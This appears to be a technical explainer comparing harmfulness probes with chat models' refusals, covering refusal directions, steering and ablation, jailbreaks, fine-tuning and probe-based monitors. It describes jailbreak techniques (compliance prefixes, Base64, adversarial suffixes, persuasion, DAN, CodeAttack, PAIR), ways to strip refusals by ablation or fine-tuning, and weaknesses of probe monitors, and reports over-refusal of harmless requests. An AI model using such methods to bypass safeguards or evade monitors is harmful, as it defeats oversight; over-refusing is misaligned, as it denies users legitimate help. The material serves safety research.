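# Harmfulness Probes and Model Refusals under Distribution Shift

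## What a probe measures, what a refusal measures, and why they can disagree

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The training works well on requests that resemble the training examples and less well on others. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% of those in languages rare there, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it later receives.

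When a model answers a request it should have declined, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues call these failures "observationally indistinguishable", since the output looks the same either way. However, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that a damaged representation of harm needs more or better safety data, while an intact representation that the model fails to use needs a repair to the link between that representation and the refusal.

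A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how harmful a request is. Researchers run it on the same requests they give the model, then compare the probe's scores with the model's responses.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Attention adds information from the current and earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) adds the result of further computation on each token separately. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

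$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and its values at a given token and layer are the activations that a probe reads. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only activations at or after the last token of the request can reflect the whole request. Many probes therefore read activations at that token or one shortly after it.

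The simplest trained probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias $b$), and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Researchers collect activations for prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", then adjust the weights $w$ and the bias until $p$ is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. This does not change the language model.

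The harmfulness direction is a cheaper alternative that needs no fitting. Take the mean activation on harmful prompts, $\mu_H$, subtract the mean on harmless prompts, $\mu_N$, and scale the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = x^\top v$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far an activation lies along the line from the harmless average to the harmful one.

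A score that separates the two groups shows only a correlation, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the reply. To test for an effect, researchers intervene while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $x \leftarrow x + \lambda v$, and ablation removes the activation's component along it, $x \leftarrow x - v v^\top x$. (If an activation has a component of 3 along $v$, ablation subtracts $3v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.) A refusal direction is one whose removal lowers refusal and whose addition raises it. The same vector can both separate the prompts and affect refusal. Aziz and colleagues found that the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts also cut refusals sharply when they ablated it in the middle layers.

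### Scoring a refusal

Two rates measure the behavioural side of the comparison. The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests the model declines, and the harmless refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it declines. The second rate is needed because a model that declined every request would score perfectly on the first but be useless.

Measuring refusals also requires a way to decide which replies count as refusals. The traditional method, phrase matching, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is fast but misses many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared phrase matching with the consensus of two human annotators on 200 replies. Phrase matching was right on 77.5% of them and missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language.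 A language model fine-tuned to judge refusals was right on 90.0%, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other.

When phrase matching misses a refusal, it counts the reply as an answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) report an audit of 135 replies that phrase matching had counted as answers to harmful prompts. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. A model judge can make the opposite error. The one that Aziz and colleagues used agreed with humans on 92.5% of 600 examples, and it mislabelled answers as refusals more often than the reverse.

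The number of replies per prompt also matters. Many studies take a single reply, generated by always picking the model's most probable next token. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, drew eight replies at random for each request and counted the request as answered if at least one complied. This standard is stricter for the model, and it is realistic where users can ask for another reply.

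### Rankings and thresholds

A probe gives each input a score, and there are two ways to evaluate those scores. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures the overall ranking without setting a threshold for flagging requests. In use, a probe needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. A common measure is recall at 1% false positives, the share of harmful inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

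A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful requests when its threshold is set to flag few ordinary prompts. Karne had 647 harmful requests rewritten to imply their aim without stating it. On these indirect versions, a linear probe on Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.91. With a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts, it caught 43% of the harmful requests.

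A model's refusals have no adjustable threshold, so they give only one pair of rates: the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts refused. A fair comparison therefore sets the probe's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. Mishra and colleagues did this for 15 models on prompts with misleading surface wording. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and about 5% of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a difference-of-means reading taken just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts. The same kind of reading at the end of the user's text caught 23%, fewer than the model refused.

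That result complicates the popular idea that models detect more harm than they act on. Mishra and colleagues also found that the better of the two readings tracked each model's own refusals, and they attribute part of that reading's advantage to refusals that phrase matching had missed.

### Four outcomes for a harmful prompt

A threshold for the probe and a rule for scoring replies sort every harmful prompt into one of four cells. The counts below come from Karne's linear probe on the 647 indirect requests. They are approximate because they combine his counts of refused and answered requests with recall figures that he rounds to two digits.

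| | Model refused (307) | Model answered (340) |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe flagged** | about 206 | about 71 |
| **Probe missed** | about 101 | about 269 |

The detection-refusal gap is the top-right cell, which counts harmful requests that a probe flags at a stated threshold but the model still answers. Here it holds about 71 requests, a fifth of those the model answered. The cell below it, where the model answered and the probe did not flag the request, is almost four times as large, and this joint failure was the usual one on this test. Karne attributes it to wording, because the harm signal inside the model weakens as a request gets less explicit, and the model answers those less explicit requests.

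The words "at a stated threshold" matter because the size of the gap depends on the threshold. Karne also scored the same requests with a harmfulness direction. It flagged 24% of the answered requests when the threshold allowed 1% of harmless prompts to be flagged, and about half when it allowed 10%. The gap roughly doubled even though the model's responses were the same.

The flagged-and-answered cell may include cases where the model recognised the harm and answered anyway, refusals that the scoring rule missed, and prompts that the probe flagged because of alarming vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that on an independent prompt set its probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A probe like that will also flag many harmful prompts for reasons that have little to do with harm.

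The missed-and-answered cell is also ambiguous. A linear probe reads one kind of pattern, usually at one layer, and the information may be elsewhere. The model refused roughly 101 other requests that the probe missed, so something in the model triggered those refusals, and the probe did not detect it at that threshold.

### Where the question came from

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why models fail to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a rewritten prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise decline, and the paper proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. If a prompt tells the model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's", its training to follow instructions favours obeying, and a refusal is unlikely to follow those words. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much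 wider range of text than safety training, so models acquire abilities that safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4, for example, could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and would answer harmful requests written that way.

Wei and colleagues built attacks based on these two principles that succeeded on over 96% of their test prompts against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. But they had access only through a chat interface, so they could show that safety training had failed on an input but could not check whether the model had detected the harm. Aziz and colleagues measured a drop in refusals across languages, which confirms that mismatched generalization also occurs in newer models.

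A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (2023) provided the first evidence from inside a model, using Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The team paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and extracted the main direction along which the paired activations differed. That direction classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when the team added jailbreaks. Vicuna's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 99% without a jailbreak to 65% with a manual jailbreak that told it to start with "Sure here's", and to 16% with an adversarial suffix, a string of near-nonsense that an optimiser had found. When the team amplified the harm signal inside the model, the refusal rates under the two attacks rose to 84% and 83%, which suggests that the signal was connected to refusal but had been too weak to trigger it.

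This is the clearest example of the detection-refusal gap, though the evidence comes from one model and two attack strings. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) tried 24 kinds of jailbreak on a later version of the same model and found that the most effective ones substantially lowered the harm reading too. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found partial support for the gap in three other models, where some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm reading largely unchanged.

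Arditi and colleagues supplied the refusal direction. They took differences of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at each layer, and at each of the template tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's text and the reply. From these candidates they kept the one that worked best as a switch. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. (Asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous.)

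They note that the vector, which comes from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. The separation that Zhao and colleagues report is one answer to that doubt. The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions, with up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them clearly distinct, yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts.

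### Probes as monitors in deployed systems

For several years this was mainly a research question about how models work, but it now matters in practice because companies run probes on live traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google has deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They argue that training a model to reject harmful queries is not robust enough by itself, and that using a second language model to check every request could double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because it uses activations the deployed model has already computed.

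A probe used as a monitor must be judged by what it adds to the model's own refusals. Karne points out that catching a request the model would have declined anyway adds nothing. The useful catches are all harmful requests that the probe flags but the model answers. Kramár and colleagues found that probes are fragile under distribution shift, which also weakens refusals, so an operator needs to know whether the two fail on the same inputs.

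## Deciding what the probe should measure: harm, topic or refusal

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of prompts in its training data. Usually one group contains harmful requests that the model refuses, and the other contains ordinary requests that it answers. The groups differ in at least three ways: the requests in the first are harmful, they concern sensitive topics such as weapons and hacking, and the model is about to refuse them. A probe could score well by detecting any one of these differences, and its accuracy on similar data would not show which one it had learned.

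The question "How do I kill a Python process that won't stop?" helps to distinguish probes for harm, topic and refusal. A probe that measures harm should give it a low score because it is harmless. A probe that measures sensitive topics, or the vocabulary that goes with them, may give it a high score because it contains a violent verb. A probe that measures expected refusal will give it a high score if the model is about to refuse and a low score if the model is about to help.

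Models do decline questions like this. Zhao and colleagues show Llama 3 refusing to explain how to "strangle options" (a trading strategy) and how to sever one's employment with a company. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such refusals to safety training, in which models learn to treat harmless phrases as cues for refusal because the phrases appear in harmful training requests. When the researchers reworded these phrases to be less like the training requests, the models refused them less often.

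A probe that measures expected refusal will find almost no detection-refusal gap, because its output mostly matches the model's behavior, whether that behavior is right or wrong. A probe that measures topic may exaggerate the gap. Only a probe that measures harm can show that a model represented a request as harmful and answered it anyway.

### Two token positions, two readings

The main evidence that a probe can measure harm separately from expected refusal comes from Zhao and colleagues. They studied the open chat models Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Their harmful requests came from the public collections AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of harm. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and XSTest, a set of safe questions containing words like "kill" and "strangle". They counted refusals by phrase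 matching.

The study compares activations at the last instruction token, which ends the user's text, with those at the last template token, which ends the template markers before the reply. Activations at both tokens can reflect the whole request, so any difference between them must come from what the model computes as it processes the markers.

The team first gave the models AdvBench requests without the markers that normally follow the instruction. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggests that the models form part of the refusal while processing the markers. The evidence is weak by itself because a prompt without its usual ending is unlike anything in safety training, and other changes to the template also weaken refusals.

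The next experiment looked at the activations. At each layer $l$ and each of the two positions, the team computed two cluster centres: the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refused, $\mu^l_{\text{RH}}$, and the mean on harmless prompts that it accepted, $\mu^l_{\text{AH}}$. They then scored a new activation $h^l$ by which centre it was closer to:

$$s^l(h^l) = \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{AH}})$$

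Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An activation with a similarity of 0.62 to the refused harmful centre and 0.58 to the accepted harmless centre would score 0.04, and any score above zero puts the prompt in the refused harmful cluster. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the score becomes $\hat{h}^\top(\hat{\mu}_{\text{RH}} - \hat{\mu}_{\text{AH}})$, the dot product of the activation with a vector closely related to the harmfulness direction.

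The refused harmful centre and the accepted harmless centre differ in both harm and the model's behaviour, so only prompts that the model handles wrongly can show which of these the activations at a token position reflect. At the last instruction token, the activations grouped by harm. On average, harmful prompts that the models had answered were closer to the refused harmful centre, and harmless prompts that they had refused were closer to the accepted harmless centre. At the last template token, both results reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The reversal appeared from the early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

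The team also checked the two tokens before the last instruction token and each marker between it and the last template token. Both kinds of mishandled prompt fell on the correct side in all three models only at the last instruction token. So a builder who contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones will get a different probe depending on where they read the activations. A probe built at the last template token, which earlier work on refusal had mostly used, will lean towards measuring expected refusal.

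Zhao and colleagues then averaged the cluster score over all layers, which gave each prompt a harm score from the last instruction token and a refusal score from the last template token. They call these scores the model's "beliefs". The two scores were correlated on prompts that Llama 2 handled correctly. But the harmless prompts it refused had clearly negative harm scores, and many of the harmful prompts it answered had positive ones.

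### The reply-inversion experiment

The team also steered the models to test for an effect on behaviour, using a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last template token. Each direction was the difference between the two cluster centres at that token. When added to harmless requests, the harmfulness direction raised Llama 3's refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The two directions were almost at right angles in Llama 2 (cosine similarity of about 0.1), but both could still have been pushing the model towards the same words of refusal.

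To separate the two effects, the team needed a task in which the model would answer yes if it judged an instruction more harmful. They took a harmless instruction, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the expected answer without steering is "No". A vector that makes the model treat the instruction as more harmful should change the answer to "Certainly". A vector that only makes negative or refusing words more likely should leave the answer as "No".

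Adding the harmfulness direction to Qwen2's activations changed its answers from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answers at "No", while subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". On harmful instructions, where the expected answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not change it. Results were similar for Llama 3 and for other wordings of the question.

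This is causal evidence because only the activations changed, while the text of the instruction stayed the same. It is most convincing alongside the earlier steering result, in which the same harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse in ordinary conversation. Here it made the model say "Certainly", and a vector that only raised the probability of a fixed set of words could not do both. The experiment is also evidence against the refusal direction being mainly a measure of harm. If it were, adding it should have produced "Certainly" too.

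The team added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the markers just before the answer, because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction tokens alone. That weak effect fits their account, in which refusal forms later. But the main comparison changed both the vector and the tokens it was added to. The team also had to choose a wording of the question for each model, because these small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original instruction.

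Reply inversion does not separate harm from topic. If the harmfulness direction mostly encodes "this is about violence", adding it to the question about the lights would make the request look like one about violence, and the model could reasonably answer that it might cause harm. One of the team's own experiments suggests that the direction partly encodes topic. They built a separate harmfulness direction for each risk category in a labelled set of harmful requests. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal directions.

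These differences affected the model's answers. The team took harmful prompts about hate, harassment and violence, subtracted the directions for various categories, and measured how often the model changed its answer to "No". Subtracting the direction for the same category changed the answer on 100% of the prompts, as did subtracting the one for adult content. The direction for political campaigning changed it on 32%, and the average over all categories was 52%. A probe built from a few categories may therefore work poorly on the rest, even if it detects harm rather than refusal on those few.

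Matching the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts deals with this more directly. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reading the same two positions in newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their harmfulness directions were only weakly similar to vectors that separated failed attacks from successful ones at the end-of-turn token. This supports the view that the models represent harm and refusal partly separately, and that differences in topic don't explain the separation. However, whether an attack fails is only a proxy for refusal, vectors from different positions and contrasts may differ for other reasons, and the study did not test for causal effects.

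Refusal can also be separated from topic. Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite unsafe requests to ask for things beyond a model's abilities while keeping the same topics, then rebuilt a refusal direction from the results. Steering Gemma-2-9B-IT with this direction raised the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The same procedure had no measurable effect when they rewrote the requests to be underspecified, so they did not find this separation for every kind of refusal.

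### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

With two scores, Zhao and colleagues could ask which one a successful jailbreak changes. They compared adversarial suffixes with prompting templates, which wrap the request in a role or story, and persuasion, which rewrites the request with a justification such as cybersecurity education.

Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harm score below zero. A monitor based on the harm score might therefore catch some suffix and template attacks after refusal has failed, but it may miss the same persuasive prompts that the model misses.

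Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B. A "Do Anything Now" prompt, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, left the harm reading high and lowered the refusal reading. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a code-completion task, lowered both to about the level of harmless prompts. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, pushed the harm reading below that of harmless prompts. The refusal reading stayed active even though these jailbreaks succeeded, so even a reading taken just before the reply can fail to predict what the model will do.

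They also found that the separation between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer and model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and most distinct in the late layers. Across five model families, they were cleanly separate at the prompt in Llama and Gemma but more entangled in Mistral and Qwen, so a builder who moves to a new model has to measure the separation again.

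Fine-tuning is a different test, because it can change a model's refusals without changing the prompts. Zhao and colleagues paired 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant replies, obtained by steering the model against its refusal direction, and trained the model only on the replies. The model began to accept harmful requests it had not seen in training, but its harm scores on those requests were almost unchanged.

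The harm score stayed stable when refusals fell after fine-tuning, which suggests that it wasn't measuring expected refusal. Topic is harder to rule out, because the requests contained the same words before and after fine-tuning, so a topic probe would have been just as stable. The team tested only this narrow kind of fine-tuning, and more extensive training might change the activations that the score depends on.

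A related result complicates the division between the two positions. After fine-tuning, the team computed the difference in activations at the last template token between harmless prompts and the harmful prompts that the model now accepted. Adding this vector to harmless requests still caused refusals, although somewhat fewer as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. Since the model was answering both groups, the activations at that token must encode something besides whether the model will answer or refuse.

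### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a classifier called Latent Guard. It computes the centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags a request when the harm score is above zero. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The test prompts were jailbreaks that had worked on each model, harmless XSTest questions it had refused and harmful Sorry-Bench requests it had answered. Llama Guard's results differ by column because each model failed on different prompts.

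| Accuracy, Latent Guard / Llama Guard 3 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks with persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreaks with templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

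Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one, which is impressive for a method that needs only two averages. Its choice of examples helped somewhat, though, because the harmless examples included XSTest questions that the model had accepted, and the harmful ones included Sorry-Bench requests that the model had refused. The last two rows therefore test Latent Guard on new prompts from the same collections as some of its examples.

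Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, its Qwen2 version correctly classified 80.1% of the safe prompts and 34.0% of the unsafe ones, compared with 92.6% and 47.2% for Llama Guard. The Llama 3 version had similar results to the Qwen2 version. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe prompts but correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe ones.

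The Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of the sexual content in OpenAI's moderation dataset and the Llama 3 version caught 27.1%, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard. Adding about 50 examples from the same category to the harmful centre raised the two versions' figures to 94.1% and 93.3%. This is an easy repair for a builder who knows which kinds of harm to expect, but it is also a further sign that the harm score depends on the topics in its training data. The figures cover only unsafe text, so they don't show how many extra false alarms the new examples caused.

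### Could the probe be reading something else?

The most serious objection to this work is that the models answered some harmful requests because they misclassified them as harmless. Sorry-Bench covers many kinds of content, and a model might answer a request for political campaign material because nothing in its training marks it as harmful. The model would then not be ignoring harm it had detected. The figures for harmful requests that the models answered bear on this objection.

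The cluster results are averages, which can lie on the harmful side even if many individual prompts do not. Latent Guard's accuracy gives a rough idea of how many did. It placed 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered on the harmful side, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. By this measure, the two newer models misjudged at least four in ten of the harmful requests they answered, so the sceptic is right about a large part of the failures. In the rest, the model could still have registered the harm and answered anyway.

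These shares depend on the threshold of zero, which Zhao and colleagues chose by default. It assigns each prompt to the nearer cluster centre, but that boundary is not necessarily where harm begins. They acknowledge that the clusters overlap and that the best threshold may be elsewhere. For Llama 2 on ToxicChat, a threshold of zero put most of the safe prompts on the harmful side. A score just above zero is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised harm in a given prompt.

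Part of the contrast between the two positions could also come from the prompts, if the positions were tested on different requests. Under the normal template, the models refused almost all requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the team turned to Sorry-Bench for answered ones. For the last instruction token, they could also use requests that a model answered only when the template markers were missing. The refused harmless questions avoid this problem because they all come from XSTest, and they too moved from one group to the other between the two positions.

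Measuring harm at the last instruction token also has a weakness, because the score can mostly reflect how the instruction ends. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built harmfulness directions at that token in models of about a billion parameters, from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the instruction's final token alone explained 97% to 99% of the variation in harm scores. Among the instructions used to build these directions, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

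These models are much smaller than the ones Zhao and colleagues studied. A direction that only tracked sentence endings would be unlikely to change a model's answer about whether a prompt could cause harm, so the reply-inversion result is some evidence against this explanation for Qwen2 and Llama 3. A builder who copies the reading position onto a new model without running the intervention has no such evidence for that model.

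The experiments covered three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. Chua and colleagues extended part of the analysis to Llama-3.1-70B, where a combined measure of the separation between the directions varied across layers in much the same way as in the 8B model. This is encouraging for larger models, but it provides little evidence about closed models, whose activations outside researchers cannot read.

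### Choosing labels and control prompts

The labels for a harm probe should come from a written policy about requests, not from the model's responses. The policy needs to settle borderline cases. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) counts it as a mistake when a model refuses to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home, because translation is a legitimate task. Another policy could call the same request harmful. Both the harmful and harmless classes should include requests that the model answers and requests that it refuses, because otherwise the labels for harm are also labels for refusal.

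A probe for expected refusal needs labels from the model's behaviour, preferably over several replies to each prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) collected 25 replies to each prompt and scored each one for compliance. It labelled a prompt as refused if at least 80% of the replies scored near the bottom of the scale, labelled it as answered if at least 80% scored near the top, and dropped the rest. This gives clean labels but removes the uncertain cases, where a prediction would be most useful. A topic probe needs labels for subject matter, with harmful and harmless requests both on and off the topic.

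A probe that cannot rely on refusal may still measure something other than harm. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate harmful requests from harmless tasks with sensitive content, using only prompts that the model had refused. Expected refusal was the same for both groups, so it could not help the probe, yet accuracy was nearly perfect from the first layer. The researchers warn that the probe may have relied on surface differences, since the two groups came from different datasets and used different words. High accuracy in the first layer is a useful warning sign, because the model has done little processing by then.

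Control prompts show whether a trained probe measures harm, topic or refusal. Each row below describes prompts whose expected score depends on which of the three the probe measures.

| Control prompts | If it reads harm | If it reads topic | If it reads expected refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, alarming words, refused | Low | High | High |
| Harmless, alarming words, answered | Low | High | Low |
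| Harmful, openly worded, answered | High | High | Low |
| Harmful, no alarming words, answered | High | Low | Low |
| Harmless, everyday subject, refused for lack of ability | Low | Low | High |

XSTest is a convenient source for the first two rows. The builder runs all of XSTest's harmless questions through the model and sorts them by whether the model refused. If the probe scores the refused questions well above the answered ones, it is probably measuring expected refusal, because harm and vocabulary are similar in both groups. If it gives both groups high scores, it is probably measuring topic.

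The third and fourth rows require harmful requests that the model answers, which the builder has to find separately for each model. A person should check each request against the policy and read the reply, so that doubtful labels and missed refusals don't count as recognised harm. For the fifth row, the builder can use requests for things a text model cannot do, such as making a phone call. Many probes will give mixed results because they respond to a combination of harm, topic and refusal. The builder can then add the control prompts that the probe misclassified to the training data, keep a fresh set for testing, and repeat the comparison at both token positions.

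## Choosing examples so that the probe cannot rely on wording

Control prompts can show that a probe has learned the wrong thing, but what it learns depends on its training examples. Many researchers take harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another. Suppose the harmful ones are questions like "How can I buy a gun without a background check?" and the harmless ones are instructions like "Give three tips for staying healthy." Most harmful prompts then end in a question mark, and words like "gun" appear almost only among them. A classifier could use punctuation and vocabulary to label nearly every prompt correctly, including new prompts from the same two datasets.

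A test's harmless prompts determine whether it exposes this problem. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) calls harmless prompts easy negatives if they come from an unrelated source and look unlike the harmful prompts, and hard negatives if they resemble them. In the paper's tests, prompt length alone separated harmful AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of 0.688, but was close to chance (0.534) on XSTest, where the safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other.

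Vocabulary usually predicts a prompt's label much better than length does. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 on 400 prompts for a classifier that used only counts of individual words, compared with 0.595 for length. The word-count classifier's AUROC fell to 0.515 when the labels were shuffled, so it had found a real difference between the two groups. Any direction that tracks the format or source of such prompts would separate them, so a high probe score on them is weak evidence that the model represents harm.

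### Probes that failed on new datasets

The best-known demonstration of this problem is *False Sense of Security* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025). They recorded the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt in seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. When they trained it on one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested it on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

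They then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. Dolly contains ordinary harmless requests, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. The table shows the share of each dataset that the probes flagged, with the BeaverTailsEval probe first and the ForbiddenQuestions probe second.

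| Share flagged | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4% / 9.4% | 29.5% / 7.5% | 34.2% / 11.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8% / 10.2% | 16.5% / 0.0% | 21.7% / 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% / 5.8% | 29.0% / 7.5% | 41.7% / 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4% / 5.4% | 13.0% / 0.5% | 16.7% / 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% / 4.8% | 10.5% / 0.5% | 12.1% / 1.5% |
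| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0% / 11.0% | 30.5% / 2.0% | 43.4% / 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4% / 5.2% | 21.0% / 2.5% | 36.2% / 6.9% |

At best, a probe caught 43.4% of the harmful prompts, and one caught none. Larger models did not reliably do better.

To find out what the probes had learned, the team first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short phrases occur in each class. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. This shows that vocabulary was enough to do well on the original test, but it does not prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach similar scores from different evidence.

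In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content in the prompts with something harmless while preserving their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that measures harm should classify these "cleaned" prompts as harmless, but across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned, harmless prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. Together, these two results are good evidence that phrasing had a large effect on the scores. But GPT-4o paraphrased only harmless prompts, so a probe that classified everything in the new style as harmless would have scored just as well. The cleaning was also crude. GPT-4o was told to choose similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder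 money", and some of the false alarms may have occurred because the text made little sense.

Vocabulary mattered too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

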